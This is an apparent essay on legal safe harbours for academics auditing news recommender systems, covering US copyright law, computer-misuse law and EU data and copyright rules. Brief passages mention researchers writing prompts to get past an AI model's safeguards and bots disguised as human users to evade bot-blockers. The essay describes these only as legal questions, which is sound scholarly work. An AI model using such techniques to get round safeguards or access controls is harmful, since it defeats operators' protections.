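# Safe harbours for researchers who audit news recommender systems: US and EU models and their limits

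## News recommenders, audits and the legal risks on both sides

A news recommender automatically selects or orders news items for a reader. Newspapers use recommenders to fill part of a front page or the list of further stories under an article. Aggregators such as Google News use them to choose among many outlets, and social platforms such as Facebook use them to build feeds that mix news with other posts. An audit is an independent test of what a recommender shows, to whom and with what effect.

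Academics who audit news recommenders need data that the operators hold. An academic who collects it without permission can face a legal claim, and so can an operator who hands it over. A safe harbour is a rule that protects someone from specified legal claims if they meet stated conditions. Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020), in a manifesto from a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, called for a safe harbour for academic research with industry data. Several legal designs could be called safe harbours, and their effects are quite different.

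### How a news recommender works

A recommender starts with candidates, the items it could show. For a newspaper, these might be articles from the last day or two. X (formerly Twitter) gathers about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the main feed, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the process through the company's published code.

A model then scores each candidate by predicting a measurable target, most often a click (van Drunen and Vrijenhoek, 2025). Engineers train the model on records of who clicked what. Someone who opens an article about the Olympic Games may care about the Games, the politics around them or one athlete, and it takes a great many clicks to tell these interests apart.

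POPROX, a US research platform that emails personalised newsletters of Associated Press articles, is a small working example. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe its model, which turns each headline into a list of *n* numbers, *a*. It condenses the headlines that a reader has clicked into a second list of the same length, *u*. The score is the dot product of the two:

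score(*u*, *a*) = *u*₁*a*₁ + *u*₂*a*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*a*ₙ

The score is high when a candidate resembles what the reader opened before. Subscribers also rate 14 topics on a five-point scale. A second pipeline scores the candidates against those ratings, and the system merges the two results before it picks the articles.

People intervene in the next step, the ranking. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, and almost all described "business rules" that constrain the output. One organisation removes political titles from certain recommendations. At another, the system had linked a report of arson attacks at a synagogue to an item about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors told the engineers that the pairing might be inappropriate. X filters out posts that are too old,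 already seen or flagged as unsafe, then adds advertisements. An auditor who had the model but not the rules would therefore be wrong about what the reader sees.

Finally, the system keeps an impression log, which records the items a reader was shown, including those not clicked. The unclicked items matter a great deal to an auditor because clicks alone show what people read but not what they passed over. The log also supplies training data for the next version of the model, so it has commercial value.

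Internal logs also have gaps. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited a mobile news app using six months of its internal records. The records contained the list of recommendations generated for a given user on a given day, but they did not show whether any item had appeared on the screen, or whether the recommendation came before or after a click on the same day. Users also reached articles through notifications, search and category tabs, and a click showed only that an article had opened, not that anyone had read it.

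### Publishers, aggregators and social platforms

Bernstein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of operator: publishers, which recommend their own journalism; aggregators, which produce none and select from other people's; and social platforms, which rank whatever their users post. Their legal positions differ, though the software may be much the same.

A publisher usually controls the rights in its staff's articles and uses agency copy under licence. An aggregator depends on rights held by many outlets. A social platform carries posts in which its users may hold copyright, and the platform may have a separate right in the collection.

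The larger difference is in who must give researchers data. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right of access to data, but only from very large platforms. These are online platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated under the Act. The right does not cover a newspaper's own website, and other recent EU data laws do not provide this access either. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek point out that the Data Governance Act, which deals with the reuse of public-sector data, exempts public broadcasters, and that the access duties in the Data Act concern connected devices and requests from public authorities. The United States has no general right of access for researchers to any operator's data.

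Publishers also differ in how much they personalise. Seven of the nine organisations in the interviews by Kareem and colleagues personalised some part of what readers see, and public broadcasters did so less than the rest. One interviewee's organisation gave everyone the same recommendations, partly because it did not want to gather much personal data. An auditor there faces a different problem, because a detailed history of each reader may not exist.

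### How auditors get data

Outside collection means gathering data without the firm's help. Its simplest form is scraping, the automated copying of what a website or app displays. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a researcher can parse the page itself or query the undocumented interface that supplies its content. Scraping works well where everyone sees the same thing. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) followed Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months without needing invented users, because that feed is available to everyone. On a personalised front page, a scraper with no reading history gets only the version shown to new visitors.

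Test accounts, or sock puppets, address this by simulating readers. The researcher gives two accounts different habits, or the same habits and different stated ages, and compares their feeds. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents that reason about each item before acting, and it varies users' attributes separately from their behaviour. This is a true experiment, and it gives the auditor more control than any other method of outside collection. But the readers are fictitious, so the results do not show how often real people get such a feed. Platforms also look for bots. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), the platform flagged some of the test accounts as suspicious and the researchers lost part of their data.

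In data donation, real users give researchers their own records. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles EU residents to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and platforms usually respond with a file that *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026) calls a data download package. Volunteers can also install a browser plugin that records what they see. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used donated data to track exposure to political content over time. The data describe real feeds, but only those of volunteers, and posts may have disappeared by the time a researcher looks them up.

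The remaining methods require the firm's cooperation. Some platforms run research interfaces, through which approved researchers can query public posts. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), Bekavac and Mayer, who also audited X's code, tested how complete these interfaces are. They ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok around elections in the United States and Germany, collected more than 4,000 posts, and then searched for the same posts through the official interfaces. Up to about half were missing. For one Instagram post, the user's browser had received 236 data fields, while the interface offered 100. Some usage limits were as low as roughly 1,000 requests a week. Both companies have since revised what they count as public, so the exact figures will have changed. The interfaces also provide no record of which reader saw each post, which is a more basic limit for an auditor.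 *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a case study of a Romanian election, concluded that TikTok's interface and data donations together still did not provide enough data for a study of election risks.

Company logs give the fullest view because they cover the firm's actual readers and can link recommendations to clicks and stated interests. They are also the hardest data to get. In Park's audit, only authorised staff could access the raw logs, so outsiders cannot check the calculations against them.

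Source code is no substitute. X released about 615,000 lines, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the working system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company left out. An auditor can often see that the code lowers a post's score, but not by how much.

### What a researcher can be sued for

*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that some platforms, in meetings with researchers, alluded to possible legal action against academics and non-governmental organisations. One afternoon's data collection can give rise to several legal claims, which punish different conduct.

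**Breach of terms of service.** Most social platforms, and many other sites, forbid automated collection. According to Brown and colleagues, an operator suing in a US court generally has to prove a valid agreement, a breach and resulting damage. Recent rulings have made this harder. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California court held that Meta's terms did not govern scraping by someone who was not logged in. In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), a court found that a non-profit's scraping of public information had not harmed the platform. These decisions offer less protection to researchers who use test accounts, because anyone who opens an account has normally clicked to accept the terms. The operator can also close the account without going to court. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* argues that the EU's DSA permits researchers to breach the terms when they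 study systemic risks, the broad social harms that the Act requires very large platforms to assess.

**Computer misuse.** The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a protected computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five in aggravated cases, such as those committed for commercial advantage. A company can also sue, typically by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the reasonable cost of responding to the offence.

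The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act poses less risk to most audits than its text suggests. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that a researcher who violates a site's terms without breaching its technical controls does not commit a crime under the Act. Courts have also found that the Act does not apply to pages open to the general public. The risk grows once an operator objects. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures' access to Facebook through users' valid accounts was lawful at first, but became unlawful when the company continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses.

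Researchers seldom plan for the risk of liability under fraud laws. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) argue in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that false names and invented identities may raise questions under US wire fraud and identity fraud laws, even where the researcher has dealt with the risk under computer-misuse law. Test accounts are among the methods they list.

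**Circumvention of access controls.** An access control is a technical measure, such as encryption or a login, that restricts access to a copyrighted work. Section 1201 of US copyright law, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, prohibits circumventing one without the copyright owner's authority. It is enough to "avoid" or "bypass" the measure. Circumvention is a separate violation from copying, so a researcher who bypasses a newspaper's paywall may be liable even if the later use of the articles would have been fair use.

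**Copyright and database rights.** Scraping a news site copies its articles, and copyright in the EU can protect even short extracts. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) cites the *Infopaq* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words could qualify. EU law adds a second right in databases whose makers invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. A scraper can therefore face one claim over the articles and another over the collection. Text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, usually begins with such copying, and EU law has exceptions for it.

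**Data protection.** Public posts and comments are still personal data under the GDPR. Researchers need a legal basis for using them, safeguards and, in most projects on social media, a formal risk assessment. The GDPR can apply to an American team with no European partner if the team tracks the behaviour of people in the EU. It also relaxes several duties for research, such as the duty to notify each person where this would take disproportionate effort. US privacy statutes restrict academics much less, because many exclude non-profit bodies or publicly available information. A test account does not represent a real person, although comments by real people may still appear in its feed. Data donated by users is personal data, and may include details of friends who did not consent.

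### What the firm risks

Data protection is the firm's first concern as well. Handing over an impression log means processing personal data about every reader in it, and the firm must be able to justify that to those readers and to a regulator. News logs are especially sensitive because the GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs. Oh and colleagues note that, under recent rulings, this protection applies whenever such a trait could be inferred. A list of the political articles that one person opened over six months would often allow that inference. Deleting the names may not make the log anonymous, because data count as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, and a long reading history can be distinctive enough to identify a reader.

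Contracts with authors and agencies are a second obstacle. A publisher licensed to run an agency's story may not have the right to share the text with a university. Licensing problems kept the Brazilian portal G1 from including articles in the data it released for research. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek report that researchers instead received an identifier, a category code and a numerical summary of each text. These data are enough to train a model to predict clicks, but are of little use for judging which viewpoints readers saw.

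US and EU law protect a trade secret only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a firm that discloses its ranking weights to someone with no duty of confidence may permanently lose that protection. Besides helping competitors, disclosure could help users game the rankings. Bekavac and Mayer report that much of the commentary on X's 2025 code release consists of informal posts that try to reverse-engineer the system or explain how to reach a larger audience.

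Finally, the audit's findings could expose the firm to legal action. Under the DSA, very large platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, taking into account how their recommenders are designed. A finding that a feed promotes illegal content could become evidence in an enforcement case. A newspaper has no such duty, but an audit might reveal that it had been profiling readers' political views without a valid legal basis, or ranking paid items as if they were news.

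These risks fall into two groups, and much of the argument over safe harbours depends on distinguishing them. Liability for sharing arises from a firm having handed data over, while liability for findings arises from wrongdoing that an audit reveals. A claim is about sharing if it would still exist had the audit found nothing wrong. For example, a reader who objects that a newspaper sent her reading history to a university has a claim about sharing, whatever the university discovered. If she learns from the published audit that the newspaper had unlawfully inferred her politics, her claim is about findings, and it would be equally valid if she had learned this from a whistleblower.

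There is a reasonable case for relieving firms of liability for sharing data, at least where the researcher keeps the data safe, because the firm takes on that risk for somebody else's benefit. Relief from liability for what the research finds would be closer to an amnesty, because a firm could protect itself from claims over past misconduct by opening its records, at the expense of the people it harmed. A company lawyer deciding whether to approve a voluntary request will consider both liabilities, and may refuse because of what the research could find even when the law has removed liability for sharing. When researchers collect data from outside the firm, the firm has shared nothing and so has no liability for sharing, but it can still face every claim that the findings support.

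### Four legal tools

People use "safe harbour" loosely for at least four devices.

An immunity from suit bars specified claims against a person who meets its conditions. The conduct may still be unlawful, and other claimants may still be free to sue. An immunity for researchers would stop a platform from suing them for scraping its site, and one for firms would stop readers from suing a newspaper that had shared its log, but neither would require anyone to share data.

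An exemption, which EU copyright law calls an exception, takes a specified act outside a prohibition, so there is no wrong to sue over. The wording of Section 1201 is typical: the ban on circumvention "shall not apply" to certain users of certain classes of works. But a user cannot rely on that exemption as a defence to a claim under any other provision of the copyright title, so a researcher may be free to bypass an access control and still infringe copyright by what they do next. An exemption also gives no right to receive data, so it is most useful to someone who can already reach the material from outside.

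A duty to disclose instead requires the firm to supply specified data to a specified kind of applicant. Under the DSA, for example, that applicant is a vetted researcher. This is someone approved to receive specified non-public platform data by a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the Act. Of the four tools, only this one can compel an unwilling firm to hand over an impression log. The duty does not necessarily protect the same researcher's scraping or test accounts, and the firm will want to know whether complying with it is a full defence to a reader's complaint.

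A contractual licence is permission from whoever holds the right. It can be quick and precise, and can include logs that no statute covers. But it binds only those who agree to it. A newspaper can promise not to sue a university over the newspaper's own rights, but it cannot waive a reader's rights under the GDPR or a news agency's copyright. The stronger party also tends to write the terms. Bekavac and Mayer note in their work on research interfaces that some platforms require researchers to submit draft publications before release.

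A single statute can combine several of these designs. Each design should be judged on whether it can protect the researcher without making the firm liable for sharing its data.

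## The US copyright model: conditional immunity and three-year exemptions

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, is a safe harbour that gives online services immunity from copyright claims if they meet certain conditions. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing access controls but exempts some kinds of research.

Admirers of the Act see it as proof that such bargains work. In the 1990s, online services risked heavy damages for what their users uploaded, and copyright owners could not sue every uploader. Congress gave the services immunity in return for removing infringing material on request, so owners can usually get material taken down without going to court. Admirers also think the research exemptions show that lawmakers can relax a strict prohibition for researchers, and relax it further as evidence accumulates. Security researchers may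 now break the digital locks on software in voting machines, cars and pacemakers. To admirers, an exemption for academics studying why a feed ranks one story above another seems much easier to justify.

### Section 512: immunity for hosts

Section 512 covers four activities: carrying internet traffic, caching it, hosting material that users upload, and linking to material elsewhere, as a search engine does. The rules for hosts matter most here because social platforms are hosts.

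Before any dispute arises, a host must register an agent with the U.S. Copyright Office to receive complaints. It must also adopt a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, tell users about the policy and reasonably carry it out. It must accommodate the standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works, but it has no duty to monitor uploads.

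Notice and takedown then works as follows:

1. The copyright owner sends the agent a written notice identifying the work and the infringing copy. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and declare under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act for the owner.
2. The host promptly removes the material and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user may send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
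4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant. It restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant sues the user first.

A host that meets the conditions does not have to pay the copyright owner damages for the infringement, and is not liable to users for removing their material in good faith. Courts can still issue limited injunctions against the host. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for the resulting harm.

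A host loses the immunity if it knows about specific infringing material, or about facts that make the infringement apparent, and does not promptly remove it. It also loses the immunity if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, or if it neglects its repeat-infringer policy. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), a federal appeals court denied the immunity to the internet provider Cox, which had such a policy but routinely reconnected the subscribers it had cut off.

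A service that loses the immunity is not automatically liable, because the copyright owner must still prove infringement and the service keeps its other defences. In 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed liability for contributing to other people's infringement, which made the immunity less valuable. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reports that Google then dropped its safe-harbour defence in a case about advertisements for counterfeit textbooks.

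This makes the bargain hard to copy for research data. Online services accepted the conditions of section 512 because they were already exposed to claims over their users' uploads. A newspaper that refuses to give a researcher its impression log faces no claim, and becomes exposed only if it shares the log. Immunity could make sharing the log safer, but it would not give the newspaper a reason to do it.

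Section 512 shields hosts from liability for their users' infringement but does not help researchers get data. Its only provision on research protects universities as network operators, under certain conditions, from liability for infringement by academic staff in the course of their research. The immunity would not help a newspaper that shared its log, because a reader's privacy complaint is not a copyright claim. A publisher can also use Section 512 against auditors by sending a takedown notice to a public repository where a team has posted a dataset of scraped articles.

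### Section 1201: the ban on circumvention

Section 1201 applies to outside collection. It prohibits both the act of circumvention and making or providing tools built mainly for that purpose. Another clause prohibits tools that defeat measures against copying. Anyone injured by a violation may sue, and a court can award $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention without proof of actual loss. The court must waive damages for a non-profit educational institution that had no reason to think it was breaking the law. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so they are a minor concern for academics.

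The 2024 final rule on GovInfo explains that Congress created a set of permanent exemptions alongside the ban. Three of them concern technical research:

- **Reverse engineering.** Someone with the right to use a copy of a program may circumvent its access controls to find out how to make an independently created program work with it. The information must not already be readily available.
- **Encryption research.** A researcher may circumvent a control on a lawfully obtained copy to study flaws in encryption, but must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. Courts also consider the researcher's training and whether the researcher told the copyright owner about the findings.
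- **Security testing.** A tester may look for vulnerabilities in a computer system with the authorisation of its owner or operator. The testing must not break other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

None of these exemptions covers a study of what a recommender shows its readers, because ranking local news low is neither a failure of encryption nor a security vulnerability. The security-testing exemption also requires the consent of the firm being tested.

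### How the three-yearly rulemaking works

Congress expected the permanent exemptions to leave gaps, so it provided for temporary exemptions that last three years. Anyone may petition for one. Petitioners submit evidence and legal argument, opponents respond, and petitioners reply. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, consults the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. In the last cycle, the Office received about 50 submissions in response to its proposed rule and held three days of hearings, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024).

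Petitioners must define a class of copyrighted works and show that their intended uses are probably not infringing. They must also show that the ban is harming those uses or is likely to harm them within the next three years. The Register weighs the effects on education, criticism, news reporting and research against the effect on the market for the works. The causation test has been very important for research, because an exemption cannot help if something other than the ban stops the researcher.

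At first, petitioners had to prove every exemption afresh every three years. In 2017, the U.S. Copyright Office introduced a shorter procedure for renewals (*Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works*). Most renewals now succeed. The U.S. Copyright Office (2023) announced that it would recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions. New exemptions are harder to obtain. In 2024, the Register recommended exemptions, in whole or in part, in three of seven proposed classes (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*). Anyone who wants to change the wording of an existing exemption must petition for a new one (U.S. Copyright Office, *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*).

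The institution in charge of the exemptions may also change. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and make the Register a presidential appointee. Joe Mullin argued in Techdirt that this would make the Office more political.

### Good-faith security research

The security-research exemption is the best example for admirers of this model. The 2015 version allowed researchers to circumvent access controls on computer programs to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The device had to be lawfully acquired, and it had to be one designed mainly for individual consumers (including voting machines), a motor vehicle, or a medical implant and its monitor that no patient was using or would use.

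Researchers also had to work in a "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm to the public. They had to use the results primarily to promote security or safety, and handle them in a way that did not facilitate copyright infringement. Researchers who broke any other law lost the exemption. The exemption did not begin for another 12 months, except for work on voting machines.

The 2018 revision dropped the list of devices and the word "controlled". It also extended the exemption to computers and networks that the researcher did not own, provided the owner or operator authorised the work. In 2021 the Librarian removed the condition that the research break no other law. Until then, a researcher who breached an unrelated statute could lose the exemption and face a claim under section 1201 as well.

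The definition in this temporary copyright rule has influenced policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a criminal statute that the Librarian cannot change. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act, and defined such research in nearly the same words.

But the exemption would be of little use to an auditor of news recommenders. It is limited to security flaws and is written for researchers who have a device to take apart. A recommender runs on the operator's servers, where the exemption applies only with the operator's authorisation. The 2021 text also states that eligibility is "not a safe harbor" from liability under other laws.

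### Text and data mining at universities

In 2021 the Librarian adopted two parallel exemptions for text and data mining, one for films and one for literary works distributed electronically. Literary works include news articles. The exemptions exclude computer programs, as well as compilations that someone made specifically for mining. The conditions are as follows:

- The person who circumvents the control must be a researcher at a non-profit institution of higher education, or a student or IT employee acting at the researcher's direction.
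- The sole purpose must be to mine a collection of works for scholarly research and teaching.
- The institution must own a lawfully acquired copy of each work, or have a licence to it with no time limit on access.
- The person may view or read the works only to verify the research findings.
- The institution must use security measures that copyright owners and universities have agreed on or, if there are none, the measures that protect its own highly confidential information. In the latter case it must describe them to a copyright owner who makes a reasonable request.

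The 2021 version let academics at other institutions use a collection only to collaborate on the research or replicate it. The 2024 revision allowed them to use it for their own mining research and teaching, through secure connections and authenticated credentials. This was an improvement because building a collection is expensive and few departments can afford to do it twice.

The exemption could help with part of an audit. An academic studying which viewpoints a newspaper publishes needs the full text of its articles, and a university with permanent rights to the newspaper's digital archive could break the digital locks on it to analyse that text. An ordinary subscription would probably not be enough, since access ends when the university stops paying. The archive also doesn't show which articles the newspaper's system recommended or to whom.

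### The refusal of an exemption for AI bias research

In the 2024 cycle, petitioners sought an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Supporters widened the request to what they called "trustworthiness" research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Copyright Office rejected it. This is the closest the rulemaking has come to a request for algorithm audits. The researchers, like auditors of a news feed, wanted to test a commercial system from outside for effects its operator might not want to publicise.

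The Register accepted that the research was important, but found that the ban on circumvention was not the obstacle to it. The researchers feared that AI companies would suspend their accounts or enforce terms of service against them, and an exemption from section 1201 would prevent neither. The Register was also not persuaded that common methods, such as writing prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, involved circumventing an access control. The Register suggested that Congress and other agencies were better placed to act.

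This reasoning is hard to fault legally. The Librarian can lift only one prohibition and could not have ordered an AI company to keep a researcher's account open. The reasoning also exposes a weakness in the admirers' argument. Security researchers gained from the rulemaking because they often had the device they were testing and section 1201 was one of their main obstacles. Most auditors of online systems, however, need continued access to a service that someone else runs.

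### What remains after an exemption

A researcher with an exemption may still have to defend the copying itself. The usual defence in the United States is fair use, which courts assess by considering the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) and *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court held that scanning whole books to make them searchable was fair use because the scans served a different purpose from the books and did not replace them. An academic who copies articles to count topics or compare rankings can make a similar argument, since readers would not use the audit as a substitute for the news.

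The fair use argument is weaker if the auditor republishes the articles. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the same court ruled against a media-monitoring service that let clients watch news broadcast clips of up to ten minutes. A research purpose does not guarantee fair use either. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the court rejected the defence for a company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. New rulings on AI training may change the limits of fair use again. The Association of Research Libraries' *ARL Weekly News Roundup* (2026) reports that libraries filed a brief on October 30 supporting fair use in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

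Fair use may not excuse the circumvention itself. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a law-firm guide, treats the two as separate questions. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether section 1201 requires any connection to infringement.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and the engineer Andrew Huang challenged section 1201 and its exemption rulemaking under the First Amendment in *Green v. Department of Justice*. They argued that the section suppresses too much lawful speech and that the rulemaking makes people ask the government for permission to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected their attempt to have the provisions struck down as a whole. A researcher could still argue that the ban is unconstitutional as applied to a particular project, but would probably have to do so in a lawsuit.

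Contract and computer-misuse claims also survive an exemption, and the operator still has no duty to hand over data.

### The Reddit and Google lawsuits

Two lawsuits from late 2025 have made section 1201 a more immediate risk for anyone scraping ordinary web pages, after years in which it seemed remote. Both concern SerpApi, a Texas company that sells data scraped from Google's search results, and SearchGuard, a system that Google launched in January 2025 to block automated queries. SearchGuard sends unfamiliar visitors a small program to run. A person's browser responds without the person noticing, while most bots fail. Both complaints allege that SerpApi gets past SearchGuard by making its bots look human.

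In October 2025 Reddit sued SerpApi, two other companies and the AI search firm Perplexity in New York. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accused them of "industrial-scale" circumvention to obtain Reddit posts from Google's results. Google sued SerpApi in California on December 19. Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado, presented the case as a defence of other people's copyrighted content in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* (2025).

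Google has lost twice so far. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) describes the first ruling, from July 20. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the claims over results with no copyrighted content, because section 1201 only protects access to copyrighted works. For results with licensed images in a box called a Knowledge Panel, Google had not shown that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the images' owners, because it had mentioned licences but not their terms.

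Search Engine Journal reported that Google's amended complaint tied SearchGuard to the copyrighted works Google licenses for search results. The judge dismissed this complaint too, in November. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that she gave Google until November 30 to correct the complaint or see the case end for good. She did not hold that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

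Reddit has had more success with its claims against SerpApi and Perplexity. Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed the main ones to proceed, in a decision that MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on July 31. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The defendants argued that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that anyone could read. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. He also found that excerpts several sentences long could be original enough for copyright.

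Despite the different results, both judges held that the right to sue extends beyond copyright owners, and both found that disguising automated queries as human ones could amount to circumvention. The cases differed mainly in the evidence of authority. Reddit described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google and the rights that its users grant it, whereas Google had only asserted that it held licences. These early rulings address whether the complaints state a valid claim, not whether the defendants broke the law.

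### The consequences for an auditor

The ban on circumvention does not distinguish between a university and a commercial service like SerpApi, which handles huge numbers of queries, although a court might have more sympathy for the university. Some audit methods resemble the conduct in these cases. A team that runs test accounts through software may use proxy servers to simulate readers in different cities and program its bots to scroll like people. If the site has a bot-blocker, its operator could describe this as circumvention.

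Simpler scraping carries less risk. Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, reports a December 2025 ruling that a crawler does not violate section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, the file in which a website asks bots to stay away. Unlike a bot-blocker, that file does not keep machines out. Data donation also looks safer because the volunteer is a real reader whom the site has chosen to admit, but neither SearchGuard ruling addressed data donation.

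The risk also depends on who runs the recommender. An aggregator is in much the same position as Google and would have to show that the outlets it links to authorised its bot-blocker. A social platform could follow Reddit and rely on its agreements with users. A newspaper has the easiest case, because it usually owns the copyright in its staff's articles and can authorise its own controls. So section 1201 could be most useful to publishers, whose own websites fall outside the EU's right of access to data.

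Damages could be large even for a modest project. Suppose 40 test accounts each load a newspaper's front page five times a day for 30 days. If a court counted each of the 6,000 visits as an act of circumvention, the minimum award would be $1.2 million and the maximum $15 million. A university could ask the court to waive damages because it had no reason to suspect a violation, but that would be hard to argue if the newspaper had sent it a warning letter.

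Auditors often publish their code so that others can check the work, but publishing a tool built mainly to get past a bot-blocker may violate the ban on providing such tools. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument that a defendant must sell the technology to be liable. The three-year exemptions cover only the act of circumvention, so they could protect a researcher who uses such a tool but not the colleague who supplied it.

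### The rulemaking due to end in 2027

The tenth rulemaking is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and announced on October 28, 2026 that the Register would recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. That exemption drew substantial opposition, so the Office will treat it as a new request. The Association of Research Libraries confirmed that the Register intends to renew the text and data mining exemption. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

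The Office has sorted the new requests and the contested renewal into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22.

Auditors would now have a better argument than the AI researchers had in 2024. Engelmayer's ruling treats a bot-blocker on publicly readable pages as an access control, which makes it easier to show that section 1201 itself obstructs an audit. They would still have to define a class of works and explain why account bans and terms of service would not stop them anyway. But the deadline for new petitions passed on August 24, 2026, and a petition in the next cycle could not normally produce an exemption before October 2030.

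## The EU exceptions for text and data mining

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), known as the Copyright Directive, contains two permanent exceptions for text and data mining, so researchers in the EU do not have to petition for an exemption every three years. Article 3 is for research organisations and for cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums. Article 4 is for anyone, including companies, but rightholders can opt out. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so in practice researchers rely on a national version, such as section 60d of the German Copyright Act.

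Article 3 is the more useful exception for an academic auditor. It removes most of the copyright risk from scraping news articles, and publishers cannot override it by contract. But it only helps with material that the academic can already read, and auditors most often lack a record of what other readers saw.

### What each exception allows

Using a program to count how often a newspaper's front page mentions each political party is text and data mining, and the copies the program makes need a copyright exception. Copyright does not protect bare facts, so an auditor can note without permission that a story about a strike was third on the page at nine o'clock.

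The two exceptions differ as follows:

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Rights lifted | Copying works, copying or extracting from databases, and the press publishers' right | The same, plus rights over copying and adapting software |
| How long the miner may keep copies | For scientific research, including checking results, in suitably secure storage | As long as the mining requires |
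| Can rightholders opt out? | No | Yes |
| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Article 7 does not override them |

Article 15 of the same Directive created the press publishers' right, which gives newspapers and magazines control over how online services, such as aggregators, reuse their publications. The right lasts two years and does not cover academic journals, as Ula Furgał explains in *Enabling Access, Fostering Innovation* (Geiger and Jütte, 2026), an essay collection on EU copyright reform. A university that scrapes a newspaper for an audit is probably not an online service in this sense, and the Article 3 exception applies to the press publishers' right in any case.

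Journalists and campaign groups that audit recommenders usually have to rely on Article 4, because research is not their primary goal. Publishers have often opted out of this exception. For content on the open web, the opt-out should be machine-readable. News Media Europe's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on Copyright* (2026), a submission by a publishers' trade body to the European Commission's review of the Directive, reports that the vast majority of publishers have reserved their rights against mining for all purposes. They typically do this through robots.txt, the newer TDM Reservation Protocol, and notices in their terms and conditions.

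Neither exception lets researchers publish the copies they make. Article 3 lets a university keep its collection of articles to verify its results, but not post the collection online for others to check. Sharing it for peer review or joint research depends on an older exception, in a 2001 directive, that member states did not have to adopt. Two teams in different countries may therefore each be allowed to scrape the same newspaper but not to exchange what they scraped. This is a problem for audits because front pages change by the hour and a second team cannot collect them later.

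### Lawful access

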